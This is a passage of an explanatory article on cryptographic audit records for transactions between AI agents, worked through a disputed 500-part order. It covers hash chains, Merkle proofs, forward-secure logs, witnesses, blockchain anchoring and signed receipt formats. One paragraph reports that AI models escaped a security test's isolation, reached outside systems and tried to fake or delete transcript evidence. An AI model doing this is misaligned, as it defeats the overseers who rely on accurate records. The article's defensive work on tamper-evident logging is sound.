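# Cryptographic records of interactions between AI agents: signatures, hash chains, selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs as audit tools

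## What a record of dealings between agents has to prove

Cryptographic records of interactions between AI agents are logs and signed messages that an outsider can check by calculation, without trusting whoever kept them. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, through tools (a search engine, a payment service) or by messaging other programs. Agents with different owners have begun to deal with each other, and when something goes wrong, a court, an auditor or the other side may need to establish which agent did what, on whose authority, and whether anyone has altered the record since. Four groups of tools serve that purpose: digital signatures; logs that link their entries with short fingerprints; credentials that let the holder show one part and withhold the rest; and zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else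 about the data.

Most of the cryptography is standard and older than AI agents. Its use between agents of different firms is still uncommon, partly because those agents rarely deal with each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, drew on talks with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. It found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely set out to connect their agents, and that customer-facing agents mostly do narrow jobs under strict limits.

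### A disputed order for 500 parts

Suppose that firm A's buying agent orders 500 parts from firm B's selling agent at 12 euros each, 6,000 euros in all. B later claims that the agents agreed on 14 euros and wants 7,000. Five records bear on the quarrel:

- the grant, in which a manager at firm A permits the buying agent to spend up to 6,500 euros on parts;
- the request, in which the buying agent asks for a price on 500 parts;
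- the offer, in which the selling agent names its price;
- the acceptance, in which the buying agent takes the offer;
- the delivery notice, in which firm B reports that the parts have left its warehouse.

Who is right about the missing 1,000 euros depends on the offer and the acceptance. The grant also matters because, at 14 euros, the buying agent would have exceeded its limit. The firms would then also dispute whether Firm A, the agent's principal (the organisation it acts for), owes money for a purchase it never authorised.

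The AI model inside an agent only produces output. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that output into actions, feeds the results back to the model and usually writes the log. When the agent needs something from outside, the harness sends a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data, such as firm A's stock database. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* is an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations find one another, exchange messages and delegate tasks. More than 150 organisations have adopted it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

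Neither the Model Context Protocol (MCP) nor A2A was designed to settle a price dispute. An example tool call in MCP's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives its sender as "my-app", version 1.0, in plain text that anyone could type. MCP handles permissions separately. The same release removed sessions, so the calls that make up one purchase share no session number unless the application adds one. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a study of an airline's agent booking hotel rooms for stranded passengers, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) point out that MCP and A2A leave commercial terms, authority and record-keeping for evidence to whoever builds on them.

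### Why ordinary logs do not settle it

An ordinary log is a file or database that its owner can edit. Firm A's harness and firm B's harness each write their own. If A's log records 12 euros and B's records 14 for the same deal, a judge can't tell from the logs alone which, if either, is correct.

The monitoring tools that developers use to debug agents have the same weakness. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) observe that these tools are designed for a single cooperative party that both produces and reads the log. This works inside one firm, but not when one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, harm follows, and a neutral outsider has to check the record without trusting either operator. Reid and colleagues describe a more mundane obstacle: each firm keeps its own records, which often contain nothing that would let an investigator link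 them to the other firm's.

Two agents can end up in a dispute over price even if neither cheats. Suppose the selling agent offered 12 euros, then sent a revised offer of 14 an hour later because the price list had changed, and the buying agent replied "we accept your offer". Both logs could be completely accurate and the dispute would remain, because the acceptance does not identify which offer it answers. Eberhardt and Habiba treat this as a central problem of business between agents. A compliance check may cover one version of an offer while the acceptance covers another, and separate logs may record both events without evidence connecting them.

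An agent may also tamper with its own log. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal security test and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, concludes that evidence about agents should not rest solely on editable records inside an environment the agents can influence.

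### Hashes, signatures, certificates and commitments

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and the same data always give the same hash. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a set of functions for computing hashes. NIST calls these functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Changing 12 to 14 in the offer will almost certainly change its hash.

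The hash function processes bytes, not their meaning. If A's software stores the price as "12" and B's as "12.00", the hashes differ even though the firms agree. Brömme therefore treats conversion to a single agreed format as a security step. A hash also protects little on its own, because anyone can compute one. If B edits the offer in its log, B can also recompute the hash, and the old hash exposes the edit only if someone outside B's control still has it.

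A digital signature is a mark on data that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Signing software usually hashes the message and then combines the hash with the private key. The recipient checks the result against the message and the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains that the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. In the parts dispute, if the selling agent signed the offer at 12 euros and firm A kept its copy, B can still edit its own log, but A holds an offer at 12 that only B's key could have signed, and A cannot forge a signed offer from B at 11.

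All of this depends on B keeping its private key secret. A thief with a copy can sign as B, and B can claim the key was stolen to escape a bad bargain. Quantum computers also threaten current signature schemes, which is a problem for records that must remain reliable for many years. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the US government approved two standards for more resistant schemes in August 2024.

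A public key is a long number that doesn't show whose it is. In a public-key certificate, an issuer whom both firms trust signs a statement that the key belongs to firm B's selling agent. The issuer's key may need a certificate too, so certificates form a chain that ends in a root key everyone has accepted beforehand. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for networks of agents, uses such credentials. Trusted software called the kernel holds each agent's private key and signs for it, so the agent's own code never has access to the key. *InterSAGE* argues that a valid signature then establishes that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless someone compromised the kernel. That conclusion holds only if the kernel observed the action as well as signing the entry. Reid and colleagues make a weaker claim about signatures between organisations, that a signed record proves only that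 the signer committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened.

A commitment is a value that fixes hidden data so that the owner can reveal them later and others can then check them. Firm B might want to fix its lowest acceptable price before the talks start without showing it to A. B's agent joins a long random number to the price, hashes the two together and sends A the hash. The random number stops A from finding the price by hashing every price from 1 to 100 euros and looking for a match. B's agent keeps the price and the number until it reveals them, and B cannot swap in another price in the meantime.

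A Merkle tree commits to many records with a single hash. Take the four messages that pass between the firms, write H for the hash function, and let ‖ mean joining two values end to end:

```
h1 = H(request)       h2 = H(offer)
h3 = H(acceptance)    h4 = H(delivery notice)

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)      h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
```

The top value, the root, depends on every record below it. If B changes the price in the offer, h2, h12 and the root all change, and anyone who kept the old root can see that the records no longer match it. To show that the acceptance is in the tree, A provides the acceptance, h4 and h12. The checker computes h3, h34 and the root without seeing the other three messages. This is called an inclusion proof, and in a large log it requires much less data than sharing every record. Adding the grant would make five entries, which do not pair off evenly. Bindschaedler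 and colleagues handle such cases by repeating the last entry.

### Five questions about one record

People who call a log "verifiable" may mean any of several things. The parts order separates them.

| Question | In the parts order | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the record? | Did B's selling agent send the offer? | A digital signature, with a certificate for the key |
| Has anyone altered it? | Did the offer always give 12 euros? | A signature, or a hash or Merkle root that an outsider holds |
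| In what order did things happen? | Did the offer at 14 come before the acceptance? | Hashes of earlier records inside later ones; outside timestamps |
| Is anything missing? | Did the agents exchange an offer that B's log leaves out? | Comparison with a record that someone else wrote |
| Is the content true? | Did 500 parts leave the warehouse? | Evidence from outside the record, such as a count on arrival |

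A signature can show which account's key signed a record, but as Eberhardt and Habiba note, it doesn't establish that the account holder may bind an organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent whose principal had authorised 20,000 dollars by mistake and cut the limit to 10,000 during the negotiation. The agent had checked its limit only once, at the start, and closed the deal above the new limit. If it had signed the acceptance, the signature would still have been valid. The grant of authority therefore needs its own record, showing what the agent could agree to and when that permission was in force.

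A record has integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered its entries since their owner committed them. Integrity doesn't cover changes made before that point. Anchoring, or lodging a file's hash with an outside party, shows that the file existed in its present form no later than that moment, as Brömme explains. If B's software wrote 14 into the offer record before taking the hash, every later check on that record will succeed.

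Hashes can partly establish the order of messages. An acceptance that contains the hash of the offer must have come after the offer, because nobody could have computed the hash earlier. A hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, orders all its entries in the same way. But this doesn't work for two records that do not refer to each other. If B's revised offer and A's acceptance crossed in transit, each firm's log can be in order without showing which message was sent first. Outside timestamps are of limited help. Brömme warns that when several agents lodge hashes at once, the order of arrival may reflect batching and network delays.

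A record is complete if it contains everything that should have been recorded. Completeness is separate from integrity, and auditors drew a similar distinction long before there were AI agents. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows it from an international auditing standard that distinguishes whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded. A hash chain can expose the removal of an entry that someone outside has already seen or fixed in place, but it can't reveal that the harness never wrote an entry. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no auditor can confirm a claim about all of an agent's actions from such a log alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their recorder.

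None of these tools can prove that what an agent recorded is true. Suppose B signs a delivery notice for 500 parts but ships 480. The signature verifies, the hash matches and the notice is in its proper place in the log. Only someone who counts the parts at A's loading dock will find the shortfall. Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs do not change this, since they control how much of the data a checker sees. B could prove that its price follows from a secret price list without revealing the list, but the list could still be wrong.

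### What kinds of evidence there are

Much of the writing on records for agents consists of designs. Brömme presents an architecture without testing its performance or security, Zhao's worked example uses records invented for teaching, and Eberhardt and Habiba specify an experiment they have not yet run. Such designs can show that the parts fit together, and sometimes where they do not.

A formal proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, but someone has to inspect a given firm to determine whether its logging meets them.

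The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event on artificial workloads. These figures help establish whether keeping such records is practical for a firm, but not whether a judge could rely on them. The team also ran tampering experiments, attacking the log on purpose to see what its checks would catch. The checks caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (a log shown in different versions to different readers) and raised no false alarms. That is good evidence that the code does what its designers intended. However, they built it to catch those attacks, and the result doesn't cover events that never reached the recorder.

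Evidence from deployed systems and incident investigations reflects real faults and incentives, but the cases are few and outsiders see only what the operator lets them see. Laws and consultations show what firms must keep and what regulators think they need. For example, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. Its duties begin in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao notes, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle any particular claim.

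## What signed, hash-linked logs guarantee in theory

### Linked timestamps

Hash-linked logs grew out of work on dating documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to give digital files the protection of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. Because a file can be edited without leaving a trace, they looked for a way to date the data itself instead of the disk or paper that carries it.

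A timestamping service provides some evidence of when a document existed. The client sends the service a hash of the document, and the service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The document stays private, and the service has nothing to store. However, a dishonest service could collude with a client and sign a false date.

Haber and Stornetta made every certificate depend on earlier ones. Each certificate contains the client's hash and the time, the hash and time from the previous client's request, and a hash of the data that linked that request to the one before it. The service also tells each client who came next. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold, which it can't do without finding two inputs that have the same hash. It can't post-date a document either, because the certificate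 would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet. The service could cheat only by fabricating a chain of false certificates so long that a sceptic who contacts one client after another gives up before reaching an honest one.

A log can use a simpler version of the same link. Let r_i be the ith record, with H and ‖ as in the Merkle tree earlier. Then

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} ‖ r_i)
```

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, uses this kind of rule in the design of a gateway that checks agents' tool calls against signed permissions and logs every decision.

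Anyone who keeps an authentic copy of h_n can detect a change to any of the n records. To see why, suppose that two different logs of the same length end in the same h_n, and compare the inputs to the last hash in each log. If the inputs match, so do the last records and the values h_{n-1}, and the comparison moves back one step. Because the logs differ somewhere, the comparison must eventually reach two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly find if the hash function is sound.

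### The parts order as a chain

Suppose firm B's log holds copies of all five records from the parts order:

```
h1 = H(h0 ‖ grant)
h2 = H(h1 ‖ request)
h3 = H(h2 ‖ offer)
h4 = H(h3 ‖ acceptance)
h5 = H(h4 ‖ delivery notice)
```

B stores the five hashes beside the records, and firm A keeps its own copy of h5. A checker tests each link by hashing the record together with the stored hash before it and comparing the result with the stored hash after it. Suppose B changes the price in the third record, the offer, from 12 euros to 14. The result of the check depends on how much else B rewrites.

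| What B rewrites | Offer link (h3) | Acceptance link (h4) | Delivery link (h5) | Stored h5 against A's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The offer and h3 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The offer, h3 and h4 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The offer, h3, h4 and h5 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Each repair moves the failure to the next link in the chain. Once B has recomputed h5, the whole chain is consistent again, and the only remaining evidence of the edit is the copy A kept.

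The end of the chain is weak because no later entry depends on h5. If A had no copy, B could delete the delivery notice and h5 together, and the remaining four records would pass every test. B could also replace the notice and recompute only h5.

Signing the hashes doesn't stop B from rebuilding the chain, because B holds the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a system that seals records of agent runs, concedes that whoever holds the key can produce a validly signed false record, and that no later check will detect it. But B can't re-sign A's messages. If A's signed acceptance contains the hash of the offer at 12 euros, B can't make it match an offer at 14. Anything that B alone signs is protected only by hashes that B no longer controls. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* lists the reliable availability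 of certain hash values as one of two things their scheme's security depends on, along with one-way hash functions.

### Forward integrity

Even when the firm that keeps the log is honest, an intruder may try to alter it. Someone who breaks into B's server on Thursday may try to rewrite Tuesday's records, and so may an agent that escapes its restrictions. If the server holds one permanent signing key, the intruder gets the key as well.

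Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offered a cheap defence, which changes the key after every entry. Their earlier paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The logging machine starts with a secret key A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For the jth entry it does the following:

1. It computes the chain value Y_j from the previous chain value and the new entry, which it has encrypted.
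2. It computes a tag Z_j from Y_j and the current key A_j. The tag is a message authentication code, a keyed fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce or check.
3. It computes the next key, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and permanently erases A_j.

Suppose the intruder arrives after the third entry and finds A_4. To alter the offer, the intruder would need to compute a new tag with A_3, but inverting the hash to get A_3 from A_4 is infeasible. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can derive every key and check every tag. The intruder can delete earlier entries but can't replace them, because their keys have been erased.

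The same idea protects the end of the log. When the machine closes a log, it writes a final record and then erases the last key. If an intruder later cuts off the last ten entries, the log no longer has a valid closing record, and the intruder has no key to make a new one.

Cryptographers call this property forward integrity, and Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined it for audit logs. It protects only entries written before the break-in. As Schneier and Kelsey point out, the attacker controls what the machine writes after that, so later entries deserve no trust. The method also can't prevent deletion. The trusted machine can detect a deletion the next time the two machines communicate, but that may be too late to recover anything.

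Forward integrity suits a firm that wants to protect its log from its own agents, provided that the agents can't read the recorder's keys as it uses them. It is much less useful to firm A in a dispute with firm B, because the scheme assumes that the logging machine behaved honestly until a certain moment and erased its old keys. If B wants to cheat, it can keep a copy of A_0 and recompute every tag. The trusted machine could also forge entries, since it has the same key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addressed this last problem by separating the creation of a forward-secure log from its verification, so that the public can verify it.

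### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A plain chain is slow to check. To prove to someone who holds only the latest hash that the log contains a certain acceptance, B must also supply every later record. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, which reduces the work for N documents from as many as N steps to about log₂ N.

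An inclusion proof is short because the tree halves the number of hashes at each level and the proof contains only one hash per level. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so a proof with 32-byte hashes takes 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a classic hash chain with a tree-based prototype for a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a randomly chosen event might take 800 megabytes with the chain, while the prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes.

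An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log with a particular root. Every new entry produces a new root. If A kept last week's root and B now presents a different one, A needs to know whether B only added entries or also changed old ones. A consistency proof lets A check this without receiving the whole log.

The hashes of the four messages in the parts order are a for the request, b for the offer, c for the acceptance and d for the delivery notice. A kept the root from before the delivery, when the log had three entries. Designs differ in how they treat an entry without a partner. In this example, it moves up a level unchanged.

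```
ab = H(a ‖ b)           cd = H(c ‖ d)

old root = H(ab ‖ c)    three entries
new root = H(ab ‖ cd)   four entries
```

B sends A three hashes: ab, c and d. A computes H(ab ‖ c) and compares the result with the old root. Then A computes cd from c and d, computes H(ab ‖ cd), and compares the result with the new root. If both match, the same ab and c went into both roots, so the first three entries haven't changed. If B had altered the offer in the meantime, ab would be different, and B would have to find a second input that hashes to the old root. The proof again grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

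Once A has checked a consistency proof, it can discard the old root, because the new one covers the same history. A can also skip entries it doesn't care about, since the hashes above them still fix their content and A can check them later. These guarantees depend on someone checking the roots. Crosby and Wallach point out that a dishonest log-keeper who knows that nobody will audit a certain root can tamper with the entries under it without being caught. Their design therefore has clients pass each new root to auditors as soon as they receive it, and it assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

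Chains remain useful alongside trees. Bayer and colleagues considered the chain the most straightforward tool where the exact sequence of entries matters. They imagined a firm that chains its own accounting records and periodically sends the latest hash to a shared service, which builds the trees.

### Equivocation

B could also keep two logs, one with the offer at 12 euros and one with it at 14, and send the first log's root to A and the second's to its insurer. B then adds the same new entries to both. Every inclusion proof that A requests succeeds, and every new root is consistent with the last one A saw. The insurer's checks succeed too.

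This is equivocation. Each log is valid on its own, so someone has to compare roots from both to detect it. When A and the insurer do this, they find two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by B. This proves that B kept two versions of the log, but it doesn't establish which price the agents agreed on.

The remedies all let auditors check whether they have the same roots. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors exchange the roots they have received (gossip), or the log-keeper publishes each root where everyone will see the same one. A dishonest log operator poses the same danger in Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle logs for the certificates that identify websites. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the Certificate Transparency specification calls for clients to gossip signed roots but leaves the method to future work.

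Witnesses offer a more definite procedure. In a protocol that Seyedkazemi Ardebili adopts from Syta and colleagues, a group of independent witnesses jointly signs each root before any client accepts it. If there are five witnesses and clients require three signatures, B would need six signatures for two conflicting versions, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness keeps a record of what it signed and refuses to sign a conflicting version. If clients require four signatures out of five, B has to corrupt at least three witnesses. In general, with n witnesses and a threshold of q, an equivocating firm needs the help of at least 2q − n of them. This assumes that A and the insurer rely on the same list of witnesses.

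Firms can also act as witnesses for each other. Schneier and Kelsey describe machines that enter one another's latest chain values in their own logs, so that each machine keeps committing its history to the others. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, similarly extended provable histories to services that distrust each other. Agents could swap hashes whenever they trade, without a central body. But a firm with only one or two partners would gain little from this, and the partners might collude.

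### Whom each kind of anchor requires the firms to trust

Storing a log's hash with a third party protects the log only as far as that party is reliable and independent of the operator. Brömme notes that an append-only log in the operator's own domain can make tampering evident but still requires trust in the operator. The main options differ in who must be trusted instead.

| Anchor | Whom a checker must trust | What the firms must settle first | Can B keep two versions? |
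|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest, sent to the other side | Nobody else, for entries the digest covers | Which key signs for B | Yes, until two recipients compare |
| Timestamp authority | The authority, to give the right time and guard its key | Which authority they accept | Yes; it stamps whatever hash it receives |
| Transparency log with independent witnesses | Enough witnesses to refuse conflicting roots | Which log and which witnesses | Only with dishonest witnesses |
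| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and leave settled entries alone | Which account posts for B | Not undetected under one account |

A signed digest is a hash or root with the log-keeper's signature on it. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, issues such digests. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that relying on them means trusting Amazon, which fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The objection is fair when only the operator holds the digests. But if B's agent sends A a signed digest after every deal, A has evidence that B can't disown. This simple exchange may well be enough for a dispute between two firms. It is less useful to outsiders, because A and B could agree to back-date a deal to deceive a tax office, and their digests would not expose the false date.

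A timestamp authority supplies an independent date, which also helps with stolen keys and ageing cryptography. If B's signed offer received a timestamp in March, B can't disown it by reporting a key theft in June, because the signature already existed when only B could have made it. Bayer and colleagues showed that a fresh timestamp can extend the validity of a signature or an older timestamp if the owner gets it before the old method breaks. The owner must submit the document and its certificate together. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper had suggested renewing the certificate alone, but Bayer and colleagues corrected this because a forger could attach the renewed certificate to a different document if the old hash function failed.

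A single authority could sign false dates for friends, like the service described earlier. Haber and Stornetta's second solution spreads the trust among several witnesses. The document's hash seeds a random number generator, whose output picks k witnesses from a public directory, and each witness signs the hash and the time. The client can't choose the witnesses, so a forger has to try one document after another until the generator picks only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory would lie, that takes about (1/ε)^k attempts. With a tenth of them dishonest and 20 witnesses, the forger should expect to need 10²⁰ attempts.

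### The Agent Flight Recorder and its claim for public blockchains

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built combines a chain, trees and a blockchain. It distinguishes an event's payload (the full content, such as the text of the offer) from its event record, which holds the payload's hash, the hash of the previous event record and a few plain details such as the tool's name and the time. The recorder groups event records into epochs. At the end of epoch t it builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's event records, with root M_t, and computes

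```
R_0 = H(M_0 ‖ 32 zero bytes)
R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t-1})
```

It then posts R_t to a public blockchain, together with a hash of R_{t-1} that points back to the previous epoch. A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain and anyone can read. The firms' messages never go on it.

Suppose the offer falls in epoch 7 and each epoch has 100 events. B gives a checker the offer's event record and seven sibling hashes, enough for a tree of up to 128 entries. Without reading the offer, the checker computes M_7 from these, hashes it together with R_6, and compares the result with the R_7 on the blockchain. If B also hands over the offer, the checker can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the event record. Changing the offer afterwards would change M_7 and therefore R_7. If B discards all of epoch 7, B can no longer produce anything that matches the pointer posted with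 R_8.

The epoch root also covers the last event in each epoch, which a plain chain leaves exposed. But an intruder can rewrite recent entries until the epoch closes and B posts its root. At one event per second and 100 events per epoch, that leaves up to 100 seconds of records unprotected. Shorter epochs reduce this window but cost more in fees. The design also lacks the short consistency proofs of a single growing tree. A million events make 10,000 epochs, so a checker must follow 10,000 pointers to confirm the whole history, although these are public and easy to compute.

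Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements (no anchor, a signed digest, a transparency log, a timestamp authority and a public blockchain) and conclude that only the blockchain removes the need for the firms to agree in advance on whose infrastructure to trust. They reached this conclusion by analysis; they built only the blockchain version and left a practical comparison to future work.

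A large public blockchain has some advantage over a transparency log when A and B had never heard of each other before their agents traded. If B has already been posting roots to the blockchain, A can check them afterwards without having joined any scheme, and B can't quietly alter what it posted. With a transparency log, A would first have to satisfy itself that the operator and witnesses are independent of B.

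A still has to know which account and which contract (a small program on the blockchain that stores the roots) belong to B. Bindschaedler and colleagues have each recorder publish these separately, for example in a signed statement from the operator. If one account posts two roots for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. But B could run two accounts and tell A about one and the insurer about the other. Each account's history would be consistent, because B would be equivocating in the statements that identify its account instead of in the log. A can guard against this by having B name its account in a signed message before the first order, but that is itself a small agreement in advance.

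A also needs the records. A root on the blockchain proves that B committed to something, but if B loses the offer or refuses to produce it, A can't recover it from the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this, limiting their claim to the medium that holds the commitments. They say that access to the underlying evidence needs a separate arrangement between the operator and its counterparties or a regulator. Unlike some blockchain systems, they say, their design doesn't need an honest observer to raise an alarm within a set period. But they acknowledge that an operator can delay posting its roots, perhaps until it has cleaned up a problematic epoch, and that someone has to watch for late roots to catch this.

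A also has to trust the blockchain B picks. To save on fees, the recorder's designers favour secondary networks that settle on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Many of these networks depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator refuses B's postings, B can force them through directly on Ethereum, so the refusal delays the record but doesn't falsify it. A private blockchain run by B's business partners would give A much less assurance.

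Strangers might also accept anchors other than a blockchain without prior agreement. In 1992 Bayer and colleagues proposed printing a daily root in newspaper advertisements. Libraries would keep the paper on microfilm in many places, and nobody would need to have made a deal with the publisher. In the Flight Recorder's comparison, only blockchains have this property, but a newspaper has it too, although it can anchor only one root a day. Racioppi explains that the EU's eIDAS rules on electronic identification and trust services also give timestamps from qualified providers a legal presumption of integrity in member states. Two European firms could then rely on such a timestamp in court even if they had never discussed which provider to use. Racioppi's own system is still under construction, and qualified timestamps are part of its target design. The presumption applies only in member states,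 so if firm B were in Singapore, the two firms might still have to agree on an authority.

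## Who signs: the agent, a gateway or the other party

An anchored record may still give only one firm's account of the deal. If only firm A's software signed an entry with a price of 12 euros, firm B can reply that the entry was already wrong when it was signed. A judge settling the dispute has to know who held the signing key and how the entries in A's log relate to those in B's.

### Four places to keep the signing key

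| Who signs the record of the deal | Who could sign false terms | Who could deny the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A's buying agent, or the platform that runs it | Firm A, the platform or a compromised agent | Firm B, which has signed nothing |
| A gateway that firm A runs | Firm A, but not the agent alone | Firm B |
| B's selling agent, as the receiving service | Firm B | Firm A |
| Both agents | Only the two sides together | Neither, once each holds the other's signature |

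In the simplest arrangement, the buying agent or its platform holds the signing key. The signature then binds firm A, which can't later claim that it accepted at 11 euros, but it doesn't bind B. Figuera (2026) adds in *Notarized Agents* that the code that misbehaves then also writes the record. A compromised buying agent could sign entries for orders it never placed.

A gateway sits between the agent and the services it calls, and signs a record of each call. The agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge a record. In Racioppi's design, the services accept connections only from the gateway, so the agent can't go around it. A gateway also records the calls it refuses. If the buying agent tried to order 900 parts and the gateway blocked the call, B's log would not show the attempt. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a receipt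 format for this arrangement. But if A runs the gateway, A can still make it sign anything, so the gateway protects A from its own agent but gives B very little protection from A.

Figuera would have the receiving service sign instead. In the parts order, his protocol, Sello, works like this:

1. The buying agent carries a signed access token that contains firm A's public encryption key.
2. B's selling agent checks the token, answers the request and writes a receipt. The receipt holds the agent's identifier, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
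3. B's agent encrypts the receipt so that only A can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. A hashes the token, uses that hash to find its receipts in the log, checks the log's proof and B's signature, and decrypts the contents.

Because the encryption key is part of the signed token, a compromised buying agent can't swap in another key and divert the receipts.

This protects firm A from its own agent and from any company that hosts the agent, since neither has B's signing key. It protects A much less from B, because Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and in the parts order the only service is B. B could sign a false receipt for an offer at 14 euros. Figuera proposes collecting receipts from several services, so that a false one stands out. For example, a bank that paid B 6,000 euros could sign one, and so could the carrier that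 collected the parts, although the carrier wouldn't know the price.

B could also sign one order twice to make it look like two. Figuera tells owners to treat receipts as a single event if they share the signer, the token, the action, both hashes and the timestamp, to the second. But B sets the timestamp, so a copy dated one second later would count as a new order. If every request had a unique order number, A could spot the copy by its repeated input hash.

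Figuera says nobody has adopted his protocol. He sees no reason for services to sign receipts unless a law requires it, payment systems make receipts a condition of payment, or customers will pay more for a service that issues them.

If both agents sign the same record, neither A nor B can change the recorded price without the other's key. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, builds a shared ledger from such records. The single operator who keeps the ledger can't alter a record undetected, but has to be trusted not to omit or reorder records. Two-sided signing is the strongest of the four arrangements for a dispute between two firms, but it requires the most cooperation, because the firms need a common format and both have to be willing to sign.

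### The receipt formats of 2026

Figuera compares Sello with seven other formats, including Farley's. Most of them keep the signing key on the side of whoever runs the agent.

| Format | Who signs | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | Uses a web standard for signed credentials |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | Has a separate receipt for the limits of an agent's authority |
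| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs beside the agent | Plans to add an independent witness |
| Attested Intelligence | A gateway on the operator's side | Bundles linked receipts for offline checking |
| AgentROA | A gateway at the edge of the operator's network | Intends its receipts for transparency logs |
| Farley's draft | Whoever runs the gateway | Gives exact rules for hashing and signing |
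| Signet | The agent's side and the server it calls | Adds the server's own signature to its responses |
| Sello | The service that the agent calls | Encrypts receipts to the agent's owner |

Figuera says only Sello has the receiver sign. But he also describes Signet's server as signing its responses with its own key, which contradicts this. Any novelty in Sello must therefore come from how it combines the receiver's signature with encryption and a public log.

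A receipt in Farley's format records the tool, the time, the signer and the decision, such as "allow" or "deny". It can also include a hash of the policy behind the decision and a hash of the previous receipt. To let two firms match their separate receipts for one action, Farley adds an optional reference:

```
action_ref = SHA-256(agent, type of action, permissions needed, timestamp)
```

A's gateway and B's gateway should compute the same reference for the order if both use exactly the same timestamp, which means they can't each read their own clock. Even then, a match doesn't show that both recorded the same price. The formula leaves the price out, so a receipt for an order at 12 euros and one for an order at 14 could carry the same reference. To tell them apart, the firms would need to add a hash of the order itself, which the format allows but doesn't require.

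Farley warns that outside evidence cited in a receipt may not be independent of the signer. If a receipt cites a statement from a fund administrator, the administrator's name doesn't prove where the statement came from, because the signer typed it. The statement counts as independent only if it carries the administrator's own signature, the reader got the administrator's key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the receipt's signer doesn't control that key. Even then, the administrator has vouched only for the statement and may never have seen the decision the receipt records.

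Farley's format is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that an author submits to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is not a standard. In June 2026 the IETF's tracker listed the draft without a publication stream, and the August revision expires in March 2027. The format is still changing. Two layouts are in use, and software that applies one layout's signing rule to the other will reject genuine receipts.

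Another Internet-Draft, *Vaara Receipt* (2026), links each decision to the evidence behind it. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026), also an Internet-Draft, matches receipt fields to European and American rules. If two firms adopt different formats, someone will still have to translate between them.

### One record, field by field

A record that both firms can use needs fields from several of these designs. Zhou's ledger supplies most of them, Racioppi's log supplies the reference to the grant, and the link to the other firm's log follows a method that Eberhardt and Habiba use for replies. For the acceptance in the parts order, the record could look like this:

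```
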